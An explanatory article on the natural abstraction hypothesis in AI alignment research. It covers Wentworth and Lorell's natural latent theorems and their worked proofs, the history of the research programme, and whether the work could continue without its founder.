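# Natural abstraction research and its dependence on John Wentworth

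## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims, and what would count as an independent result

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world allows compact high-level summaries, and that many kinds of mind, human and artificial, will learn roughly the same ones. In April 2021, John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), announced a project to test it. His post on the forum LessWrong, *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them down in a standard format. He has worked on the mathematics of the hypothesis ever since, in recent years with David Lorell.

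Alignment researchers care about natural abstractions because of the kinds of things people value. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth said he cares about his pants, windows and trees, and not much about fluctuations in quantum fields. If an AI system modelled the world in wholly alien terms, it might have no concept of a tree, and the only way to give it a goal about trees would be to specify arrangements of particles. If the system shares the concept, researchers could look for it in the system's internal representations and point the system's goals at it. *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the latest of Wentworth's yearly posts on his research, describes roughly this strategy: understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, choose a good target among them, and redirect the system's search towards it.

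### Three claims under one name

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions (independent numbers) than the system has. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people already use, such as trees and cars. The third, convergence, is that a wide range of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries.

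Any of the three claims could fail even if the other two held. The world might abstract well while different minds still divide it into different concepts, or minds might agree with one another on concepts that no human has. The wording also varies in strength. In the slides for his Topos Institute talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth limits human-compatibility to most human concepts, which allows exceptions without specifying how many would refute the claim.

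"Far away" has a technical meaning here. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes the world as a graph of causes and draws nested layers around a system, so that the system can influence things outside only through every layer in turn. Statisticians call such a layer a Markov blanket. The layers usually follow distance in space and time, since physical things act directly only on their neighbours, but any sequence of such layers counts.

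In the same interview, Wentworth tied his theorems to the part about information at a distance, where, he said, "the actual math I do comes into it". He had started with convergence and then offered human-compatibility as an obvious next guess. When asked which agents would converge, he said the mathematics did not yet address the question.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long outside review of the work, separates the universality hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, from what it names the redundant information hypothesis, that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions well. These are different claims, though readers sometimes conflate them. Neural networks could share many features for reasons that Wentworth's equations do not capture, and the equations could be sound mathematics about summaries that few minds learn.

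### A gas and a gear

The standard example is a gas in a sealed box. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. If the error grows tenfold each time, an observer who knew a velocity to ten decimal places has lost all ten after ten collisions. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, so the observer can still know these. The observer's best remaining prediction of the velocities is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical spread of molecular velocities, calculated from those three numbers. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* Wentworth stresses that this holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Any real observer starts with some uncertainty, which the collisions then multiply.

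The physics in this example was developed independently of Wentworth. The mathematician Yakov Sinai studied a ball on a square table with a disk cut out of the middle. According to *Dynamical billiard* (Sletsjøe, 2021), this system came out of the study of molecules in an ideal gas. On Sinai's table, two nearly identical trajectories separate exponentially. On a plain rectangular table, according to the mathematics magazine Plus, they may also separate, but only at a steady rate. So something as simple as the shape of the table can determine how fast a mechanical system loses its details. Abstractability is a claim about most systems, and a gas is a favourable example to start from.

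Here, "erase" means that information is lost to an observer who knew the starting state only to finite precision. *CSW's Ideal Gas* (2017) is an online simulation of a two-dimensional gas that anyone can run forwards or backwards, so its exact state never loses information. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* attributes the observer's loss to sensitivity rather than to the smallness of molecules, because large-scale predictions come to depend on ever later digits of the starting conditions. The gas example therefore holds for every physically possible observer, but it would fail for one with infinitely precise knowledge.

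Wentworth asks in *Anatomy of a Gear* why people model a gearbox as a set of gears rather than as one sealed unit or a cloud of atoms. Describing the motion of a patch of metal with n atoms takes 3n numbers. Neighbouring atoms vibrate partly in step, but the correlation fades over a short distance, so the detailed motion of one patch is nearly useless for predicting the motion of a patch on the far side of the gear. The average motion of a patch's atoms, however, gives a decent estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning, and therefore of the average motion of every other patch. The many dimensions of one patch's motion thus constrain those of distant patches almost entirely through one number, the gear's rotation speed.

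In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth identified two properties in this example. The first is redundancy, meaning that an observer can recover the rotation speed from any small patch. The second is mediation, meaning that once the observer knows the rotation speed, the remaining rattling in patches far apart is statistically independent, so the speed summarizes everything those patches have in common.

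*Anatomy of a Gear* acknowledges that the choice of summary depends somewhat on what someone wants to know. Position, orientation and motion are enough to predict where a rigid object will go, but predicting the sound it makes when struck requires information about its vibrations. Chan, Lang and Jenner accordingly interpret convergence as the claim that different minds learn different subsets of a common set of abstractions. One system might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, while none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom.

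Chan, Lang and Jenner add that the set of natural abstractions has to be roughly discrete. If it were continuous, one mind might track a weighted sum of speed and temperature while another tracked a slightly different sum, and they would have no definite concept in common. It is also an open question which minds use these abstractions. They report Wentworth's working guess as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which is broad enough to cover both brains and trained networks.

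Both examples are good evidence for abstractability in the systems they describe, but weaker evidence for the rest of the hypothesis. Energy and rotation speed were in textbooks long before anyone asked for a general theory of abstraction, so the examples show the theory agreeing with answers its author already had. Neither example includes a mind. Wentworth calls this style of argument "territory-first". It establishes that certain numbers are all an observer can usefully keep, which implies convergence only for minds that need to predict the system and have learned to do it well. A result about the energy of a gas is also still far from a result about anything people value.

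### Five tools for measuring information

Rotation speed satisfies redundancy and mediation only approximately, as does almost any summary of a real system. Information theory gives a way to measure the approximation error in bits.

Entropy measures uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to state an outcome. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. *CSW's Ideal Gas* displays this quantity, in slightly different units, for the velocity of a single particle.

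Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of another. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the example of a fair coin toss and a written record of it that has a 10% chance of being wrong. Reading the record reduces uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to 0.47, so their mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

Two quantities X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once you know Z, learning X tells you nothing more about Y. Suppose two clerks record the same coin toss without consulting each other, and each has a 10% error rate. Their records agree 82% of the time, so each record gives some information about the other. But if you saw the coin land heads, the chance that the second clerk wrote "heads" is 90% whatever the first clerk wrote. The conditional mutual information, which is the information X and Y still share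 once Z is known, is zero.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much worse a model predicts outcomes than the true probabilities do. If P gives the true probabilities and Q the model's, it is Σ P log₂(P/Q). If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a 90% chance, the divergence is about 0.74 bits per toss. The measure is not symmetric. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model gives heads a 50% chance, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss.

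These quantities also measure how far a condition is from holding exactly. If the two clerks had whispered to each other, the conditional mutual information would be slightly above zero instead of zero. An approximation error, written ε, is a number of this kind, and a theorem about approximate summaries has to bound how fast such errors grow.

The last tool is the latent variable, or latent, a quantity that a model uses to explain the data but that is not observed directly. A coin's bias is one example. If the coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, its bias is probably near 0.7. The bias resembles the gear's rotation speed, because the tosses are independent given the bias, and either half of them would give about the same estimate of it.

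Convergence is difficult for latents because two agents can learn the same environment and make identical predictions about it, yet explain those predictions with different latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latents translate into the other's. Their answer is the natural latent, which satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

### Whether it is true, and whether it needs Wentworth

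Very few people work on natural abstractions. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, lists four people, including Wentworth and Lorell, and estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time equivalents. Because the field is so small, it is reasonable to ask what would remain of it if Wentworth stopped.

Whether other people could continue this research without Wentworth is a separate question from whether the hypothesis is true, though the two are easy to confuse. The Shallow Review entry lists *Natural Latents* among the field's outputs next to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a paper by Minyoung Huh and three co-authors on convergence among trained networks. Evidence that networks converge bears on the universality hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether anyone besides Wentworth and Lorell could repair a broken proof about natural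 latents, or would know which theorem to try next. Conversely, an outsider who finds a cleaner proof of one of Wentworth's theorems shows that other people can continue the work, but adds no evidence that real minds learn natural latents.

Research on the hypothesis could therefore stop as soon as Wentworth moved to another topic, even if the hypothesis were true, and a dozen capable people could work on it for years even if it were false.

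### Four degrees of outside contribution

Other people can explain Wentworth's work, check it, extend it, or reach the same results independently, and each of these provides different evidence about whether the research programme could continue without him.

Explaining the work means restating it so that others can follow it. A successful explanation shows that the ideas can be passed on to other people. This is a minimum, because a programme that nobody else could explain would end when its founder lost interest. But an explainer may still depend on Wentworth. Chan, Lang and Jenner confirmed their understanding with him in person and showed him a draft. This surely made their account more accurate, but it also makes the account weaker evidence that a stranger could have learned the same things from the posts alone.

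Checking a result means testing it oneself, whether by rebuilding a proof, rerunning an experiment or finding the mistake. This matters because of how Wentworth writes. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* he aimed for "physics-level rigor", expected his proofs to contain subtle errors, and left some awkward limits for a mathematician to tidy up later. He still judged abstractability "basically proven", provided that the proofs basically held up and the loopholes were not critical. He may have been right that the errors were repairable, but readers have to rely on his judgement until somebody else works through such a proof.

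Chan and Lang each wrote out a formal proof of one of Wentworth's theorems, so their review checks his work as well as explaining it. Such checking lets others accept a programme's results without relying on its founder's authority. But if other researchers only checked Wentworth's work, nobody would produce new results after he left, though the sound ones would still stand.

Extending the work means producing a new result within its framework, such as a theorem, algorithm or experiment that Wentworth did not already have. This bears most directly on the programme's survival, because a research programme needs new results to continue. How independent a result is depends heavily on who chose the problem. A student who solves a problem that Wentworth posed, with his regular advice, has shown that his methods can be taught, but the judgement about which problems deserve the effort is still Wentworth's.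 That judgement may be largely tacit knowledge, which practitioners use without having written it down. An outsider who finds a problem in the published work, solves it and convinces others that it mattered has produced one result without Wentworth's help.

Arriving separately means reaching the same idea from another starting point. It shows that the idea would exist if Wentworth had never written anything, which an extension of his work cannot show. It is weaker evidence about the programme, since people who arrive separately have their own definitions and open problems and may have no reason to take up his. Their independence also needs checking, because researchers who read the same forum and attend the same workshops pick up ideas from one another without keeping track. Sinai's work on billiards is clearly independent, but it covers only the physics of the gas, not minds.

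Agreement between two formulations can also support the idea itself, as long as they were derived independently. Wentworth found that abstraction as redundancy and abstraction as information at a distance were basically equivalent, and he took this as strong evidence that he was on the right track. However, both formulations were his own, and by his own account he reached redundancy by noticing that his earlier theorem required it. The same agreement between two people who had never read each other's work would be much stronger evidence.

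## From one researcher to a pair and their students

Wentworth had been posting about abstraction since about 2020. He announced his project on 6 April 2021 and at first pursued it largely by himself. He planned to focus on it for six months and then re-evaluate. His subsequent review described his reasoning more than his results, so readers can see where he got stuck.

Wentworth planned an experiment for each of the hypothesis's three claims. He would test abstractability by simulating a realistic system in low-level detail and checking whether a few numbers could capture the information that mattered far away. He would test human-compatibility by checking whether those numbers matched anything a person would recognize. He would test convergence by training a predictor or an agent in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, then looking for those abstractions in what it had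 learned.

All of these experiments needed an efficient way to compute information at a distance, which Wentworth didn't have. The obvious method averages over every combination of values that the noise between two distant places could take. This is a #P-complete problem. Such problems involve counting solutions, and nobody knows a fast general method for them. Storing the answer is also hard. Wentworth's example was how the states of some patches of wood in a chair depend on the states of patches elsewhere. If each patch had only 10 possible states, a complete lookup table for 50 patches would have 10⁵⁰ entries.

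He therefore spent the six months on tools. He already had a proof of concept for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and he hoped to extend it to more complicated systems through linear approximations. He could then use engineering, experiment and theory to correct one another, which he considered the fast way to make progress. The plan "ran straight into a brick wall" because a linear approximation stays accurate only while deviations are small, and in a chaotic system such as a gas they grow exponentially.

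The main results he listed after six months were two theorems. One, now known as the Telephone Theorem, is that information can travel a long way through a system only if the system approximately conserves it. The other generalizes the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classic result in statistics about when a summary of fixed size can capture everything a growing dataset shows about an unknown quantity. Wentworth advised readers to skip his post on the second theorem unless they wanted dense mathematics. Two outsiders, Chan and Lang, eventually proved the theorems formally for *Natural Abstractions*, with Chan proving the Telephone Theorem and Lang the other.

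Part of Wentworth's confidence that the problem was tractable came from biology. In college he argued to a professor that nobody should expect to understand evolved systems deeply, because organisms did not evolve to be understandable. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he credits Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* as a major reason he changed his mind. Random mutations can easily connect almost any of the proteins that switch genes on and off, yet the networks these proteins form do not look random, and people can interpret much of their structure. Wentworth came to expect the same of neural networks at a time when, as he remembers it, most people assumed they were an inscrutable mess. It took particular judgement to spend years on an idea suggested by a textbook that anyone could read.

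Wentworth's work on abstraction was also part of a larger interest in agency. AXRP interviewed him in May 2022 about his plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, and the topics included how *E. coli* bacteria find sugar and whether a financial market counts as an agent.

### Training other people

In 2022 Wentworth also became a mentor in MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, which pairs new researchers with established ones and was then run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). In its call for that summer's cohort, SERI (2022) named six mentors, including Wentworth, and had applicants answer selection questions specific to the mentor they wanted. The final cohort had seven mentors and 31 participants, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*, and the programme lasted five weeks online and eight in Berkeley.

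Wentworth treated the summer as an experiment in how to produce strong researchers, and explained his methods in *MATS Models*. He put his participants in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a blend of "facilitator" and "distiller", someone who restates research so that others can follow it. He mentioned more than one team, so if every team was full he had at least six participants, or about a fifth of the cohort.

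He based the arrangement partly on Jason Crawford's essay *Shuttling Between Science and Invention*, about the invention of the transistor. Its inventors repeatedly noticed semiconductors behaving strangely. This is presumably why Wentworth wanted theorists and experimentalists in the same team, since someone has to notice the odd result and someone has to explain it. He returned to the example in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, where he imagined trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. He would make sure he could build prototypes quickly and measure everything he could. Whenever a result looked weird, he would find out exactly which variables he had to control to reproduce it.

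Every team had a distiller, so Wentworth was training people to explain research from the start. The other two roles gave students practice in theory and experiment. What students do after the summer is better evidence of whether the research can spread than the training itself.

Thomas Larsen was one of the summer participants. MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, a profile on the programme's website, credits him with a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety from his time there. He joined another cohort under a different mentor, Nate Soares, and continued his work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in alignment research. He then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project and a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. He has had a successful career in AI safety, but none of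 the work the profile describes is specifically about abstraction.

Leon Lang joined in the winter 2022 cohort. SERI (2022) listed at least sixteen mentors in its call for that cohort, so applicants had far more choice than in the summer. Lang worked on the 2023 review and also co-wrote *Factored space models*, a paper about causality between levels of abstraction. Its other authors include Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, but not Wentworth. Of the two students, Lang is therefore the clearer case of someone who went on to work on abstraction with other people.

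But Lang also trained under his PhD advisor, Patrick Forré, a mathematician in Amsterdam with long experience in machine learning. Lang more likely learned how to formalize a theorem during his doctorate than in a few months of mentoring. Wentworth may have supplied the problem and Forré much of the technique. If so, Lang's case shows that the research can attract people who already know how to prove theorems.

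At the end of 2022, Wentworth still counted training competent people as one way he could influence the field on his own. He also considered writing a paper that would tempt complex systems specialists to develop the theory further.

### David Lorell

By late 2023, Wentworth had a regular collaborator in David Lorell. Together they developed natural latents, which dealt with the poor handling of approximation that Wentworth had regarded as the biggest problem in his earlier mathematics. They then spent three or four months trying to build an image editor based on the theory, but it did not work very well, and they returned to theory. In 2024 they worked out a version of natural latents for Solomonoff inductors, idealized reasoners that consider every computable explanation of their data, and applied it to the meaning of words. They also spent several weeks trying to apply the theory to fluid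 mechanics, without a notable result.

Wentworth estimated at the end of 2024 that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive. They thought they needed another increase of about the same size to be on track. The estimate is his own impression of his output, so it is a poor measurement, but it suggests that he regarded Lorell as far more than an assistant who wrote up finished ideas.

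It is much harder to tell what Lorell could do without Wentworth. Chan, Lang and Jenner stated who wrote each part of their review and who proved each theorem. Wentworth and Lorell give no such breakdown in their 2025 paper, so readers can't tell which of them found a proof or first thought the question worth asking. The yearly posts don't help much either. Wentworth introduces the 2025 one by saying that he writes a post each year on "our plan", so the plan is joint, but he is the one who writes it down. A substantial result by Lorell alone would be better evidence than more joint papers.

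The paper, dated 5 September 2025, gives LessWrong profiles and personal e-mail addresses as contact details and names no university or laboratory. Its acknowledgements mention only the two funders. Other people may well have read drafts, but the paper credits nobody outside the pair with checking its proofs.

Wentworth and Lorell hope that their result will give others something to build on, in theory and in experiments, and encourage them to look for their own ways into the problem. But by the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that alignment would soon settle on a shared set of problems and methods, though two years earlier he had been counting on the field to move towards him. He and Lorell now assumed that they would have to do more of the work themselves, with help from fewer people on narrower projects.

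### Money and headcount

The two funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are philanthropic funds that support work on risks from AI. The acknowledgement doesn't include the amounts of the grants or the period they cover, so it doesn't show how long the pair could continue. It also doesn't show whether either fund would pay someone else to take over the research.

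Current MATS terms give some idea of what an additional researcher costs. For participants who continue after the main programme, MATS arranges $7,680 a month for stipend and housing, plus $8,000 a month for computing, of which a theorist would need little. The default extension is six months, and participants can apply for six more, which would bring stipend and housing to about $92,000 for the full year. MATS has recently accepted about 80% of extension applicants, so money may not be the main obstacle for a student who has already done well in the main programme. But acceptance depends partly on the mentor's evaluation, so a new theorist who came this way would still need someone able to judge the work.

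Shallow Review's entry, *Natural Abstractions*, gives a very rough estimate of one to ten full-time equivalents. Wentworth and Lorell would account for two of these if both work on it full-time, leaving zero to eight for everyone else. The entry also names Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat has his own theory, condensation, so he is not simply continuing Wentworth's work.

The entry's list of outputs makes the field look more crowded. Of the first eight, only *Natural Latents* is by Wentworth and Lorell. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, also on the list, has 33 authors, more than three times the highest estimate of the whole field's size. Most of them evidently count as researchers in neighbouring fields who study how minds and networks represent the world for their own reasons.

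### Why Wentworth chose abstraction

Wentworth's yearly posts on his plan record how the direction of the research has changed. *The Plan − 2023 Version* gives the fullest argument for working on abstraction. He looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many possible routes to safe AI, instead of trying to make one particular plan succeed. A problem that blocks every route he can think of will probably also block the routes he hasn't thought of, including whichever one the world takes.

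Abstraction is his main example. Researchers who want to find and edit a concept inside a neural network have to decide which pieces of the network to treat as concepts, such as single neurons or directions in the space of the network's activity. These pieces are often polysemantic, meaning that one piece responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers pick units that are easy to measure instead of finding out which units the network and its environment make natural. Researchers also need a precise description of the human concept before they can check that the network's version matches it.

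The problem also arises in the theory of agents. Wentworth would like a mathematical test that could detect, in a physics simulation, anything that robustly makes copies of itself, as a bacterium does. A bacterium's offspring never match it atom for atom, so the test needs a definition of "copy" that ignores the right differences. He guesses that finding this definition, which is a question about abstraction, is about 80% of the problem of designing the test.

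If Wentworth is right about the bottleneck, other researchers should arrive at problems like his through their own work, whether or not they have read him. They won't necessarily use his mathematics to solve them.

### The change of focus in 2025

*The Plan − 2025 Update* reports that the pair focused mainly on natural latents in 2023 and 2024. Their main focus then shifted, though they still published some work on natural latents in 2025. They call natural latents a major "foothold" on the problem of abstraction, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. They are now looking for the next foothold and do not know what it will look like.

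This shift partly tests how much the research depends on Wentworth. The theory of natural latents now has precise definitions and published proofs, and its founders give it less attention. If other people continue to prove things about it, that part of the work can survive without him. The test is only partial because Wentworth can still answer questions and say which results matter. The search for a new foothold is also much harder to join than the work it replaced. An outsider can check a proof about natural latents line by line, but the new work does not yet have a definition, and deciding what it should be is the kind of work that depends most on one person's judgement.

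The pair have at least published a list of the problems they are stuck on. They group the problems under two approaches: the territory-first approach of the gas example, and a mind-first approach, which looks for regularities in how trained systems represent the world. They expect progress on either to make the other much easier.

### Open problems in the physical world

The territory-first approach was the main focus for several years and is the more developed of the two. Besides the theorems, the pair can sometimes use natural latents to divide a high-level description into parts. For example, they can represent an electronic circuit as separate wires and transistors by looking for parts of the overall summary that are natural latents over different chunks of the physical circuit.

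The pair cannot yet say how a mind should represent the information in a summary. The conditions for a natural latent concern only which information the latent carries. If the temperature of a gas in kelvins satisfies them, so does the cube of that temperature, because anyone who knows one can calculate the other. Yet scientists use temperature rather than its cube, and the pair would like to know what makes some representations natural.

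The pair have a similar difficulty with laws. The theory might show that pressure, volume and temperature belong in a high-level description of a gas, but it is little help in finding the equation that connects them, PV = nRT. They want general rules for what such laws look like, and an efficient way to derive them from the low-level physics.

Going from the summary back to the details is also hard. Suppose someone knows how fast a gear is turning and wants to generate a realistic sample of the vibrations in one small patch. The atoms at the edge of the patch push against atoms just outside, so the sample has to start with a realistic state for that boundary. The pair do not know how to generate one. Natural latents account for the signals that travel a long way, but the boundary also contains local detail that the summary leaves out.

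Circuit diagrams, dependency graphs and almost every other technical drawing consist of boxes joined by lines, a format mathematicians call a string diagram. The pair's remaining question is why this format is so common in high-level descriptions, and whether anyone could prove that it works for all natural abstractions.

A reader who replied to the post suggested that the answer is a human limitation. People can't follow many interacting causes at once, so they diagram only what is simple enough to draw. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, because it would need an enormous number of arrows. Chemists simulate the molecules instead, and diagram the simulation code. Another reader thought that an explanation in words might be possible for a less precise question, such as why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −108 °C.

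The methanol example is a good objection. If people leave whatever they cannot draw out of their textbooks, then counting textbook diagrams is a biased way to find out how the physical world is organized. To answer the objection, the pair would need to show that string diagrams also suit systems no one has tried to explain, or that minds with quite different limits would end up with the same format. The exchange is also a small sign that outsiders can contribute to these problems once the pair describe them in plain terms.

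### Open problems in trained systems

The pair understand the mind-first approach less well. The idea is to train neural networks on data from the physical world, preferably images or video, find out how the networks represent it, and repeat this with different designs and datasets to see what stays the same. Ideally, researchers would learn how a network stores the structure of its environment before they knew what that structure was. They could then read natural abstractions out of trained networks.

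The pair say they have some tools for this, but none that addresses the central problem. One is the commutative diagram, in which two routes from the same starting point must lead to the same result. For a gas, one route might simulate every molecule for a minute and then average the energy, while the other averages first and then applies a high-level law. If the results agree, the high-level description works. When the pair apply such diagrams to neural networks, they find some surprising approximate solutions, including sparse activations, where only a few of a network's units are active at once. They cite the post *Toward Statistical Mechanics of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* as a rough idea of what a real start on the central problem might look like, but add that it is probably not the right approach.

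They also expect to need singular learning theory, or something like it. This is a mathematical theory of learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It relates what a network learns to the shape of its loss landscape, the surface showing the network's error at each setting. The pair value the theory mainly for its picture of what it means for a network to have learned something.

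Another reader objected that the picture is misleading because the standard theory describes Bayesian learning, which in effect tries every setting of the parameters on all the data. Real networks learn by small local steps and try only a tiny fraction of those settings. Suppose a solution has 1,000 internal pieces that are useless until all are in place. A local method would need roughly e^(1000c) steps, where c is a constant that depends on the method, so it would never find the solution. If the network can learn the same solution in chunks that each reduce the error a little, and the largest chunk has 50 pieces, the number is closer to e^(50c). What a network learns would therefore depend on the path to a solution as well as on how good the solution is.

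The reader had not tested this idea or fully worked out the mathematics. If it is right, it affects more than the choice of tool, because two networks with the same data could end up with different concepts if they had different stepping stones within reach. A mind-first theory would have to explain when networks diverge in this way and when they converge.

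## The natural latent theorems and an outsider's second proof

Two agents can agree on every prediction they are able to compare and still have different concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a toy case in which Alice and Bob predict the same list of numbers. Alice treats the numbers as independent rolls of one biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network. Whenever they try to bet, their odds are about the same. Alice's model contains the bias of a die, but she can't tell from the matching odds whether anything in Bob's network corresponds to it.

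Wentworth and Lorell connect this problem with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularized it. In their September 2025 paper, they ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers. The answer rests on two theorems with short proofs.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, who hold their beliefs as probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. They observe two quantities, X₁ and X₂, which Wentworth and Lorell usually picture as two regions separated in space or time. They agree on the probability of every combination of values, but may disagree about anything else.

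A latent M satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M)

The error in this condition, ε_med, is the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | M).

A latent R satisfies redundancy if each observable is enough to calculate it:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a "redund". Their example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of the bike. In the approximate version, the entropies H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂) must each be at most ε_red, so either observable leaves almost no uncertainty about R.

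Each condition is easy to satisfy without the other. X₁ is a mediator, because once you know X₁, X₂ gives you no more information about it. A constant, such as the number 7, is a redund, because you can calculate it from anything. But X₁ can include information that X₂ lacks, and a constant carries no information. A natural latent must satisfy both conditions, so it contains everything the two observables share and nothing that belongs to only one of them.

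### Any mediator determines any redund

The first theorem, "Mediator Determines Redund", concerns two latents, M and R, over the same observables. If M is a mediator and R is a redund, then R is a function of M.

To prove the exact case, fix the value of M. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself. Let p be the probability, given M, that R has some particular value r. The probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal r is p, because they always agree, and also p², because they are independent. So p = p², which means that p is either 0 or 1, and R has only one possible value once M is known.

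Real summaries satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell need a proof that keeps track of errors. They use Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show how to factor a joint probability. The error of a diagram is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the factored one. Their main tool, the Dangly Bit Lemma, applies when X nearly determines Y, so that H(Y | X) is at most ε. They can then hang a copy of Y from X in any diagram that contains X, which increases the error by at most ε. The exact increase is I(Y; Z | X), where Z is everything else in the diagram. This is at most H(Y | X), the uncertainty left in Y once X is known.

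The proof for two observables then takes five steps.

1. Begin with the mediation diagram X₁ ← M → X₂, which has an error of ε_med.
2. Hang a copy of R from X₁. The diagram becomes R ← X₁ ← M → X₂, and its error is at most ε_med + ε_red.
3. Hang a second copy of R from X₂. The diagram becomes R ← X₁ ← M → X₂ → R, with an error of at most ε_med + 2ε_red.
4. Remove X₁ and X₂, leaving R ← M → R. Ignoring variables cannot increase a KL divergence, so the bound still holds.
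5. Calculate the error of this last diagram. It is the information that R shares with itself once M is known, which is simply H(R | M).

Therefore H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red. The largest coefficient is 2, so if the errors are small, knowing M leaves very little uncertainty about R.

The proof uses only two observables, even if the system has many more. A reader of the LessWrong version asked whether redundancy over any subset of the observables would be enough. It would be, if the subset contains at least two. With only one observable, there is only one place to attach a copy of R, so the argument can't start.

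### From one latent to another agent's latent

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. By the first theorem, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator, and any other contains at least the same information. It also determines every redund, so it is the largest redund. If the same observables have two natural latents, each must determine the other. Mathematicians call such quantities isomorphic, and they differ only in their labels, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the approximate case, each latent keeps a small, bounded entropy once the other is known.

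The entropy of an exact natural latent equals the mutual information I(X₁; X₂), because the latent contains exactly the information the observables share.

The second theorem, "Guaranteed Translatability", applies these results to two agents, Alice and Bob, whose latents are both mediators. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

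The "if" half holds because every mediator determines a natural latent. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines Alice's. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left about her latent is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice her redundancy error.

For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell consider two latents Bob could choose. He could choose X₁, since it is a mediator. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. He could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, and the theorem already assumed that her latent mediates.

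Another reader pointed out that the last assumption is necessary. Without it, Alice could use a constant, which is a function of every latent Bob might choose but explains nothing. Readers also found that the paper's diagram of the second theorem omits two conditions stated in the text, that Alice's latent mediates and that the guarantee holds for all of Bob's possible latents. If the guarantee held for just one of them, the proof could not substitute X₁ and X₂. These faults are only in an illustration, but they show that people outside the pair read the argument closely.

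### A shared bit and a noisy copy

The simplest natural latent is a shared bit. Suppose S, N₁ and N₂ are independent fair coin tosses. Let the observables be the pairs X₁ = (S, N₁) and X₂ = (S, N₂), and let S be the latent. Either observable determines S, so redundancy holds exactly. Once S is known, only N₁ and N₂ remain uncertain, and they are independent, so mediation also holds exactly. The entropy of S is 1 bit, which equals the mutual information between X₁ and X₂.

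Bob might organize the same information differently, storing N₁ and a second bit that records whether N₁ matches S. Each bit alone is independent of S. But his latent as a whole is a mediator, so the theorem guarantees that it determines S, and Alice can recover S by combining the two bits. The theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob has a separate component for her concept, and someone who looked for S one bit at a time would conclude that it wasn't there.

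A bit and its noisy copy have no exact natural latent. Let X₁ be a fair bit and let X₂ be the same bit, flipped with probability 0.1. If X₁ is the latent, mediation holds exactly, but redundancy fails because X₂ leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁. If the latent is constant, redundancy holds exactly, but mediation fails because the latent accounts for none of the 0.53 bits that the observables share. Other latents might balance the two errors differently, but none can remove both. Exact redundancy requires that the latent can be computed from either observable alone, so f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty. Since all four combinations of X₁ and X₂ can occur, both functions must always give the same value, which makes the latent constant.

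The noisy copy also shows how loose the bound can be. Let Alice's latent be X₁ and Bob's be X₂. Both are exact mediators, and Bob's latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The general bound, twice the larger redundancy error, is 0.94 bits. Alice's latent has only 1 bit of entropy, so this guarantee is almost useless. Approximate translation is useful only when the errors are small compared with the latent's entropy.

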